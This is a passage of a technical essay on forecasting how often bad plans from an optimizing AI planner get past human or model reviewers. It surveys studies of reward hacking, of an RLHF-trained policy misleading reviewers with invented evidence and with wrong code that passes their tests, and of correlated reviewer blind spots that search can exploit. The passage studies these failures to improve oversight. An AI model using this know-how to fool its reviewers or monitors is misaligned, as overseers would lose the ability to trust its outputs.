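Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts policy regret for real reward models. Policy regret is the gold reward a policy loses by optimizing a proxy instead of the gold reward itself. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, flipping a different proportion of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, and they measured regret for each of the 90 resulting pairs.

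Accuracy predicted how well the policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But policies optimized against reward models of similar accuracy could have quite different regret. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as search increased, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. These reward models differed mainly in how many flipped labels were in their training data. Human reviewers also differ in what they know and what they overlook, so accuracy may be an even weaker predictor for them.

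A small change to the 1/(*n* + 1) example shows how accuracy can miss the errors that matter. Suppose the reviewer badly misjudges 1% of drafts, chosen independently of quality, and adds 10 points to their scores. In nearly all pairs neither draft is affected, and accuracy is still 75%. About 2% of pairs contain one misjudged draft, which wins whether or not it is better, so the reviewer gets half of those right. Overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.5%, but the error share changes far more:

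| Drafts | Error share without the misjudgements | Error share with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misjudged, and a misjudged draft almost always has the top score. With 1,000 drafts, about ten are misjudged, and the planner selects the best-looking of those ten, so the error share falls again. A forecaster who had tested only up to ten drafts would have expected the error share to fall throughout.

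Accuracy predicts regret better when the test resembles the search. For best-of-*n*, Wen and colleagues found the strongest correlations between the two when the test compared mid-ranked answers with low-ranked ones. For reinforcement learning, which pushed the policy further, comparing high-ranked answers with mid-ranked ones worked better. Matching the subject also helped. Regret on mathematics problems under best-of-*n* had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat. A test of factory reviewers should therefore use factory plans, including enough that the planner's search would select.

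### What to look for in a published curve

Most published curves show average proxy and gold reward. To convert one into an error share, a forecaster also needs:

- The selection rule, the largest *n* tested, and whether the drafts were independent.
- A definition of a bad output, and the proportion of the base policy's outputs that meet it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from an imperfect verifier depends on how well the generator covers good answers as well as on the verifier's error rates.
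- The proportion of selected outputs that are bad at each *n*. If this is missing, the standard deviation and lower percentiles of their gold reward allow a rough estimate. In the 1/(*n* + 1) example, assuming a normal distribution with the right average and standard deviation gives 1.1% at 100 drafts, when the true figure is 1.0%.
- Separate score distributions for good and bad outputs, with the number of labelled outputs near the top. About *n* drafts have to be scored for each one that ranks in the top 1/*n*.
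- Results for individual tasks, or at least for easy and hard tasks separately, since an average can rise while selection fails on some of them.
- The source of the gold labels and how often they are wrong.
- The reviewer's approval rates for good and bad outputs, measured on selected outputs. Without these, the curve gives the error share of plans that reach the reviewer, not of plans that the reviewer approves.

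## Checking the forecast against human reviewers

In the worked example with 1,000 drafts, the error share was 13% if the reviewer approved 20% of the bad plans the planner selected, and 27% if the reviewer approved 50%. Both approval rates were assumptions. A few studies have measured how often people approve wrong outputs from language models, including models optimized for approval, and their results narrow the range somewhat.

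### People reviewing a policy trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a policy's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each question, the policy chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the policy they were judging.

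A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and most people could read only about a fifth of that in the three minutes available.

The experimenters used three training rewards. For question answering, they trained one reward model on human verdicts about similar answers, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They trained another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The programming reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as one reviewer's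 verdicts did with another's (0.63).

| Task and training reward | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they don't rise because the policy failed on different questions. Each setup had about 100 such questions. With one verdict per question, a 95% interval would run from about 11 to 38 percentage points for the first increase and from about 5 to 32 for programming. The direction is more certain than the size, since between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors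 on the trained policy's outputs.

Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the increases are easier to compare as odds, the number of wrong outputs approved for each one rejected. Training multiplied these odds by about 2.7 in both question-answering setups and by 2.2 in programming.

Reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 for the untrained policy's and writing slightly more tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote before training, but afterward they could pass all three to five, even though those tests had played no part in training. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the reviewer recognized that it was wrong. The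 trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. In question answering, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every benchmark test. Reviewers judged 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the extra mistakes came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The comparison is less clear for question answering than for programming, because the true reward for question answering ignored the policy's argument. The arguments were often so unconvincing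 that reviewers chose "unsure", which the study counted as a rejection. Some wrong answers may therefore have been rejected without anyone finding the mistake.

### The dispute over the training setup

Researchers who later re-ran the question-answering experiment found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, which left too little text to answer most questions. The task-specific reward model was never given the passage, which is consistent with the training inputs listed in the original paper's appendix, and the general reward model also scored answers without it. A policy trained this way has little chance to earn more reward by answering correctly, but it can learn to sound convincing. In the re-run, trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The programming setup was less affected, with about 30% of the problem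 descriptions cut short.

The same researchers then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a model that could read that much text, and let it reason before answering. Reward and correctness now rose together. When they removed the passages and kept the other changes, correctness was much lower, but it still did not fall as reward rose. The missing passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. The researchers did not repeat the human reviews.

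The original team replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long source, and they stood by their claim that the policy had become misleading without anyone intending it. This defence is partly convincing, but the judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had more information than the model was given. Although the judges couldn't read the passage either, they saw quotations that software had checked against it.

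The critique doesn't undermine the reviewer measurements, because the reviewers had the full passage and still approved many more wrong answers from the trained policy. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary outputs can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for outputs optimized against a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the 24-point increase as typical. The programming result is somewhat more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program, though it depends on only ten reviewers.

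A factory planner could easily be in the same position as the question-answering policy. A reward model that is given only the plan can't check whether a supplier has spare capacity in March, and the planner may not have that information either. Training would then reward confident claims about the supplier whether or not they were true.

*RLHS* (2025) found a related gap in a human study with a different training setup. Participants used a chatbot in a simulated marketplace and rated their satisfaction immediately and again in hindsight. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got marginally higher immediate ratings than one trained on simulated hindsight, but it got lower hindsight ratings and served participants' actual interests less well. Approval of a factory plan is also immediate feedback, since the reviewer gives it before anything is built.

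### Approvals that take many attempts

The error-share formula implies that harder problems can have a higher error share even if the reviewer's false-positive rate stays the same, because fewer of the drafts are good.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, looked for this effect in mathematics. A language model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program passed those whose final answer matched the reference answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. In the two harder groups, every attempt before the passing one had failed. Three people with mathematics PhDs then checked 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models checked 1,000 from each group.

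| Attempts needed | Bad, according to people | Bad, according to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | Bad, according to a 72-billion-parameter general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Rao and colleagues call these false-positive rates, but they are error shares as defined here, because they are proportions of the solutions that passed. With 100 solutions per group, each figure from human review has a standard error of four to five percentage points. The difference between the easiest and hardest groups is clear, but the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance.

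The theory in the paper explains why the number of attempts matters. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, assume that every good solution passes, and suppose that nothing is known beforehand about the problem, so that any proportion of good solutions is equally likely. If only one of *N* attempts passes, Rao and colleagues prove that the chance that it is bad increases with *N*. Working out their integral gives a simple formula:

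error share = *Nf* / (1 + *Nf*).

The odds that the solution is bad are *Nf* to 1. With *f* = 16% and the midpoint of each group's range, the formula gives 24%, 36% and 51%, all within one standard error of the human figures. A constant false-positive rate can therefore account for the whole rise, although this is only a rough test, with one adjustable number and three data points.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the chance of the first approved plan being bad does not depend on how many drafts the planner is allowed to write. That result holds when a project's proportion of good drafts is fixed and known. When the proportion is unknown, a long run of rejections is evidence that it is low. For a factory reviewer with a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a 9% chance that a plan is bad if it is the first to pass in ten attempts, and a 50% chance if it is the first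 in a hundred.

The model judges found the same trend but far fewer bad solutions. The reasoning model reported about half as many as the people, and the general model about a quarter. These ratios were fairly stable across the groups, so a forecaster might use a model to estimate the trend and a small human sample to correct the level. But each solution had only one human checker, so part of the difference could come from strict checkers rather than lenient models.

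Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check solutions whose final answers were right. They counted a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated or misread a concept. Their methods included tree search and best-of-*n*, in which a reward model chose among up to 256 solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples whether a program or a person judged it, but human-judged accuracy stayed lower throughout. A steady gap between the two measures is a smaller proportion of the accepted solutions as accuracy rises, so this result doesn't mean that the share of errors was growing.

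Counting a problem as solved when any sample had the right final answer produced a much higher share of false positives among apparent successes than best-of-*n* did. One lucky solution is enough under that measure, much as a planner looking for a bad plan needs only one to pass. False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks, as Rao and colleagues also found. The tests did not include models trained to reason at length, so the rates themselves may be out of date.

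Both studies count a solution as bad if its answer is right but its reasoning is faulty. This standard is too strict for factory plans in one way, since a plan may work even if its justification is poor. But a company has no reference answer to compare a new plan with, so its reviewer has to rely on the reasoning much more than these verifiers did.

### When the planner argues for its plan

Khan and colleagues had people and language models judge answers to questions about stories the judges could not read, with help from models that could. In consultancy, one model argued for an answer, and the judge didn't know whether it was correct. The experimenters assigned the model the correct answer half the time. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers. Models could quote from the story, and software marked genuine quotations.

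Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the models were by drawing up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another language model predicted the judge would find most convincing. This is best-of-*n* with predicted approval as the proxy reward. When the judge was a language model, more selection made consultancy less accurate and debate more accurate. Consultants gained more from selection when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so their arguments for wrong ones had more room to improve. If a reviewer already approves most good plans, more persuasive planners would similarly raise the approval rate for bad plans more than for good ones.

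Human judges saw only arguments that were each selected from 16 candidates. They were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% without help. In consultancy, accuracy is the average of the true-acceptance rate *t* and 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-acceptance rate, so 78% accuracy means *t* is 56 points higher than *f*. At that accuracy, a judge who accepted 95% of right answers would have accepted 39% of wrong ones. Model judges were only 54% accurate in consultancy, so they accepted right answers just 8 points more often than wrong ones.

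Model judges were therefore much easier to mislead than people in this experiment, so a forecast based on them would have been too pessimistic. They also missed flaws that people caught in the mathematics solutions, which would have made the forecast there too optimistic. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that the direction of the error can depend on the judges' instructions. On the same 1,920 programs, 16 per problem, a small change from strict to lenient wording moved some model judges from accepting too few of the selected programs to accepting far too many.

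The most common human error in consultancy was failing to get the consultant to reveal the quotations that would have exposed a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an earlier human study, in which consultants obscured the relevant evidence. Selection may do less damage if reviewers can look for evidence on their own.

Reviewers could also approve only plans they feel sure about. In debates without questions from the judge, Khan and colleagues found that discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. But in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' question-answering task, reviewers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained than before. A confidence threshold that works on ordinary plans may therefore fail on plans optimized for approval.

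Newer human studies mostly compare forms of review rather than amounts of search. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares debate and consultancy for people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A company can use these results to choose how to review plans, but not to predict how errors would grow if its planner did ten times as much search.

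### How quickly errors grow

Two levels of optimization are too few to determine a curve. In the first increase that Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. After twice as much optimization, the rate would be 89% if it kept rising in a straight line, 83% if the same amount of optimization always multiplied the odds of a false positive by the same factor, and 65% if it had already levelled off. All three curves fit the data equally well. Stiennon and colleagues tested more levels with human judges, but on summaries whose faults those judges could see.

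The clearest data on the number of drafts come from Rao and colleagues, who planted a fault in a verifier. They changed the reference answer to "0" for 20% of their training problems, so that the verifier would pass any solution ending in 0. At least one draft matched the false answer on 4.3% of the altered problems when the model wrote two drafts per problem, and on 28.1% when it wrote 16. If each draft had the same independent chance of a match, the two-draft rate would predict about 30% for 16 drafts. This supports the earlier formula for the chance that one or more bad plans pass, at least when the planner finds the fault by luck. A planner that had learned where the fault was would need far fewer drafts to hit it.

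The false-positive rate can also rise with task difficulty. *OSReward* (2026) tested model judges that decide from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. On tasks of more than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that the whole task was done. A long factory plan may have the same problem if the reviewer has time to check only part of it. This would add to the effect of having fewer good drafts. If a fifth of the drafts for a hard project are good and the reviewer approves 90% of those, raising the false-positive rate from 20% to 37% raises the share of approved drafts that are bad from 47% to 62%.

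For the factory example with 1,000 drafts, a forecaster could start with a reviewer who approves 20% of ordinary bad plans and multiply the odds of approval by 2.2 to 2.7, the range from the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. The reviewer would then approve 35% to 40% of the bad plans the planner selects, and the error share would rise from 13% to between 21% and 23%. This is a reasonable stress test for a planner trained to win approval, but the multiplier comes from hurried reviewers and a disputed training setup. No study here measured the same human reviewers at enough levels of search to estimate the multiplier at 10,000 drafts.

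## Allowing for reviewers who share blind spots

A company can add reviewers to catch one reviewer's mistakes. Suppose three people separately review each factory plan, each approves 10% of bad plans, and the company goes ahead only if all three approve. If their mistakes are independent, a bad plan passes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it passes 10% of the time, the same as with one reviewer.

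### What a second or tenth reviewer adds

Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each plan its own chance of fooling a reviewer. A plan with an obvious flaw might fool 1% of reviewers, and one with a subtle flaw might fool 95%. Across bad plans, these chances follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its mean is the ordinary false-positive rate *f*, and its concentration κ controls how much the plans differ. When κ is very large, every bad plan has the same chance and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. When κ is near zero, each bad plan fools either everyone or no one.

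The chance that *k* reviewers all approve a bad plan is then

*f* × (κ*f* + 1)/(κ + 1) × (κ*f* + 2)/(κ + 2) × … × (κ*f* + *k* − 1)/(κ + *k* − 1).

With *f* = 0.1 and κ = 1, three reviewers give 0.1 × 1.1/2 × 2.1/3 = 3.85%, which is 38 times the figure for independent reviewers. Each factor is the chance that the next reviewer approves a bad plan that all the earlier ones approved:

| Reviewers | All approve, if independent | All approve, if κ = 1 | Chance that the last reviewer approves what the others approved, if κ = 1 |
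|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.85% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.3% | 91% |

The second reviewer nearly halves the share of bad plans approved, but the tenth catches only 9% of the bad plans the first nine approved. Even a hundred reviewers who share blind spots would together approve 0.17% of bad plans, which is more than three independent reviewers would approve.

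The correlation between two reviewers' mistakes in this model is 1/(κ + 1), so κ = 1 means a correlation of 0.5.

Requiring unanimity also loses good plans. If each reviewer approves 90% of good plans, three independent reviewers all approve 73% of them. If κ = 1 for good plans too, three reviewers all approve 83%, because they tend to reject the same ones. When half the plans are bad, the share of approved plans that are bad falls from 10% with one reviewer to 4.5% with three of these correlated reviewers. Three independent reviewers would reduce it to 0.1%.

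### Search finds the plans that fool everyone

Suppose the planner simulates three reviewers and discards any draft that one of them would reject. If every bad plan had the same 10% chance of fooling a reviewer, this screening would not help bad plans get past the real panel, which would still approve 0.1% of those it saw. But if κ = 1 and the simulated reviewers have the same blind spots as the real ones, the bad plans that survive screening fool a real reviewer 77.5% of the time on average. The panel then unanimously approves 54% of them, compared with 3.85% of bad plans without screening.

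A planner that can't simulate its reviewers can get a similar advantage by writing many drafts, if the company lets it choose among the approved ones. If a planner wants a bad plan and writes 100 drafts, half of them bad, at least one bad draft passes three independent reviewers 4.9% of the time. With κ = 1, this rises to 86% for three reviewers and is still 48% for ten.

Selection favours the plans most likely to fool one reviewer. When reviewers share blind spots, those plans are also the most likely to fool the rest of the panel.

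### When majority voting makes things worse

Many panels decide by majority vote instead of requiring unanimity. In the example with κ = 1, a majority of three reviewers approves 8.8% of bad plans. One reviewer approves 10%, and a majority of three independent reviewers approves 2.8%. Adding more voters can't bring the rate below 7.7%, because that proportion of bad plans would fool more than half of all reviewers.

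Voting can even raise the error share. Let *T*ₖ be the chance that a majority of *k* votes approves a good plan, and *F*ₖ the chance that it approves a bad one. The error share depends on the reviewers only through the ratio of these two, so Iyengar's condition for *k* votes to do worse than one is

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁.

Voting hurts if it increases false approvals by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each receive approval from 75% of votes, and the rest from 5%. A single vote accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large majority vote accepts the 60% that most votes approve. Suppose 40% of all answers are correct. If 90% of correct answers always win approval and the other 10% never do, both methods accept the same 90%, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 44% with a single vote to 50% with the majority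 vote. If each correct answer instead receives approval from 60% of votes, the majority vote accepts all of them, and that share falls from 54% to 47% even though more wrong answers also pass.

Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language-model judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, the figure would have been about 15%. Replacing one randomly picked judge's vote with a majority of nine such votes multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026. This made accepted answers less reliable on 61% of the problems. The overall effect was negligible, though, since the rate of ending with a correct answer changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

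Extra votes helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of final answers that were correct rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. Voting therefore helped the same eight judges on one kind of problem but not on another, so a company can't assume that a panel that reviews budgets well will also review structural designs well.

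### Reward-model ensembles

These judges voted on answers that nobody had optimized to win their votes. The experiments closest to a panel under heavy search use ensembles of reward models, in which several models score each output and a rule combines their scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five copies of a 44-million-parameter proxy on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels, and in some runs the experimenters flipped 25% of these to imitate disagreement among people. They tried three ways to combine the scores:

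- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest score, called worst-case optimization. This resembles unanimous approval, since an output clears a threshold only if every member scores it above that threshold.
- The mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the scores, called uncertainty-weighted optimization.

With best-of-*n* up to 12,500 drafts, the ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than the average single model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. Gold reward never began to fall under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty. It did begin to fall under the mean when labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average.

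Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which barely lowered the gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the gold reward a lot. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

Randomly flipped labels are probably a favourable test for ensembles. Models trained with different seeds can fit random mistakes differently, but they will all learn a consistent preference in the labels, such as one for long answers.

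Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and came to a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. So they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

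The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they each picked the best of 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

Models with the same pretraining also missed more of each other's errors. Going from one draft to the best of 64 raised the score by 2.21 when the model that selected the draft did the scoring, by 1.96 when models with the same pretraining did, and by 1.68 when models with different pretraining did. Scoring by models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much overrating (0.25) as scoring by models with different pretraining (0.53).

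Diversity improved the results modestly. When an ensemble with varied pretraining picked the summary, a larger reward model scored it above one from the base policy in 90.0% of cases. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons and could have picked up the same errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model as the judge. Under that judge, varied pretraining kept its advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for best-of-*n* chat replies.

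Some errors remained in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the replies were lists, compared with 8% in the training data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All the members had learned to score these features highly, so their scores showed no disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble averages away independent errors but converges to whatever bias its members share.

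### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies might seem to solve this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between members' errors).

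With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

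Pairs of judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The "correct" label was the majority view of 100 annotators, so on ambiguous items some of the judges' errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

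Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, so the vote discarded correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that using better models won't by itself remove the problem.

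Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity may help less than expected. If two reviewers approve bad plans at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve a bad plan with probability

*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

A second reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the first's can be a bad choice if it makes more errors. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

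### Panels of people

The formulas apply to people as well as models, but the correlations may be very different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three reviewers with 10% false-positive rates had correlations in the human range, they would all approve between 0.5% and 1.9% of bad plans. That is well below 3.85%, but still 5 to 19 times the rate for independent reviewers. Errors in probability forecasts are only a rough guide to errors in approving plans.

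People's errors can be correlated even when they work separately. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone, and a factory plan will have such parts too.

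Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine models. This comparison is biased in favor of the humans, because the majority of the same annotators defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

A more basic problem with expert review of plans is that experts often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If each pair has a right answer and researchers' errors are independent, 53% agreement means that each researcher picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. Positively correlated errors would make that figure lower.

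The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons on which a researcher was confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, and most of the other models were near chance. The models shared a blind spot, which was to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points. The benchmark measures agreement with expert preferences rather than approval of bad plans, so it gives no false-positive rate. But it is a reason not to assume that adding a model to a panel of experts will make the panel more reliable.

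After pairs of researchers talked through their disagreements, their agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59% to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Recordings of the discussions suggest why. About 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, which are errors a colleague can correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize. If one reviewer persuades the other in such a case, the panel has two matching verdicts but no more evidence. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they talk, so that the company can still measure how correlated their mistakes were.

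A panel of specialists can approve fewer bad plans than independent reviewers with the same individual approval rates. Suppose a third of bad plans have a soil problem, a third a supply problem and a third a legal problem, and the panel has one specialist in each field. Each specialist approves 5% of plans that are bad in their own field and 80% of other bad plans, or 55% of bad plans overall. Three independent reviewers with that rate would unanimously approve 17% of bad plans, but this panel would unanimously approve only 3.2%, because one member is likely to notice each kind of problem. Under majority vote, the panel would approve 66% of bad plans, since the two non-specialists would usually outvote the specialist.

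Such a panel is weak at catching flaws that no single field covers. For example, the foundations may be sound and the delivery schedule realistic, but heavy deliveries start before the ground can bear them. People who read the same plan also all lack whatever information it leaves out, however different their training. In this they resemble an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons, although people can ask for what is missing.

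### Estimating shared errors from jointly reviewed plans

A company can measure this on its own panel. It needs a set of plans that it knows to be bad, preferably ones that the planner's search selected, and it has every reviewer judge every plan without conferring. Suppose three reviewers judge 100 bad plans:

| Reviewers who approve | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 5 |
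| All three | 4 |

The reviewers gave 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 approvals in 300 verdicts, so the average false-positive rate is 10%. Each plan has three pairs of reviewers, which makes 300 pairs in all. Both members approved in 5 + 12 = 17 pairs, or 5.7%. If the reviewers erred independently, the expected rate would be 1%, so the correlation is (0.057 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.52, and κ is about 0.9.

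Four unanimous approvals in 100 plans are enough to reject independence, under which we would expect 0.1. The true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so estimating it precisely would take more plans. The company should repeat the exercise with good plans, since the correlation may differ, and with separate sets of easy and hard plans.

The company also can't tell from three reviewers how well ten would do. Even if it knew exactly how often none, one, two or all three approve a bad plan, and these rates matched the Beta example, the rate at which all ten approve one could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%. It would be 2.9% if that share of bad plans fool every reviewer, and 0.3% if no plan fools everyone but about 11% of bad plans each fool 71% of reviewers. To tell these cases apart, the company has to show some bad plans to many more reviewers.

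When nobody knows which plans are bad, we can still find some of the reviewers' shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A company could do the same with claims from a factory plan, for instance that a supplier can deliver by March and that it can't. If two reviewers both accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The rate of shared errors is at least the proportion of such cases. It can be much higher, because reviewers who consistently believe the false statement share an error without contradicting themselves.

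The measured correlation then goes into the forecast. In the stress test for 1,000 drafts, 40% of the plans that reached review were bad, and a reviewer approved up to 40% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. The table gives the error share if the company requires unanimous approval and the Beta model holds, with the same correlation for good and bad plans:

| Correlation between reviewers | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
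|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 5.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 12% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 15% | 9.2% |

Ten reviewers would also reject 26% to 65% of the good plans, with the fewest rejected at a correlation of 0.5. A company that has not measured the correlation in its own panel could start with the range given by the rows for 0.1 and 0.3, or use the row for 0.5 if the planner has trained on the same reviewers' approvals.

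## Extrapolating to planners stronger than those tested

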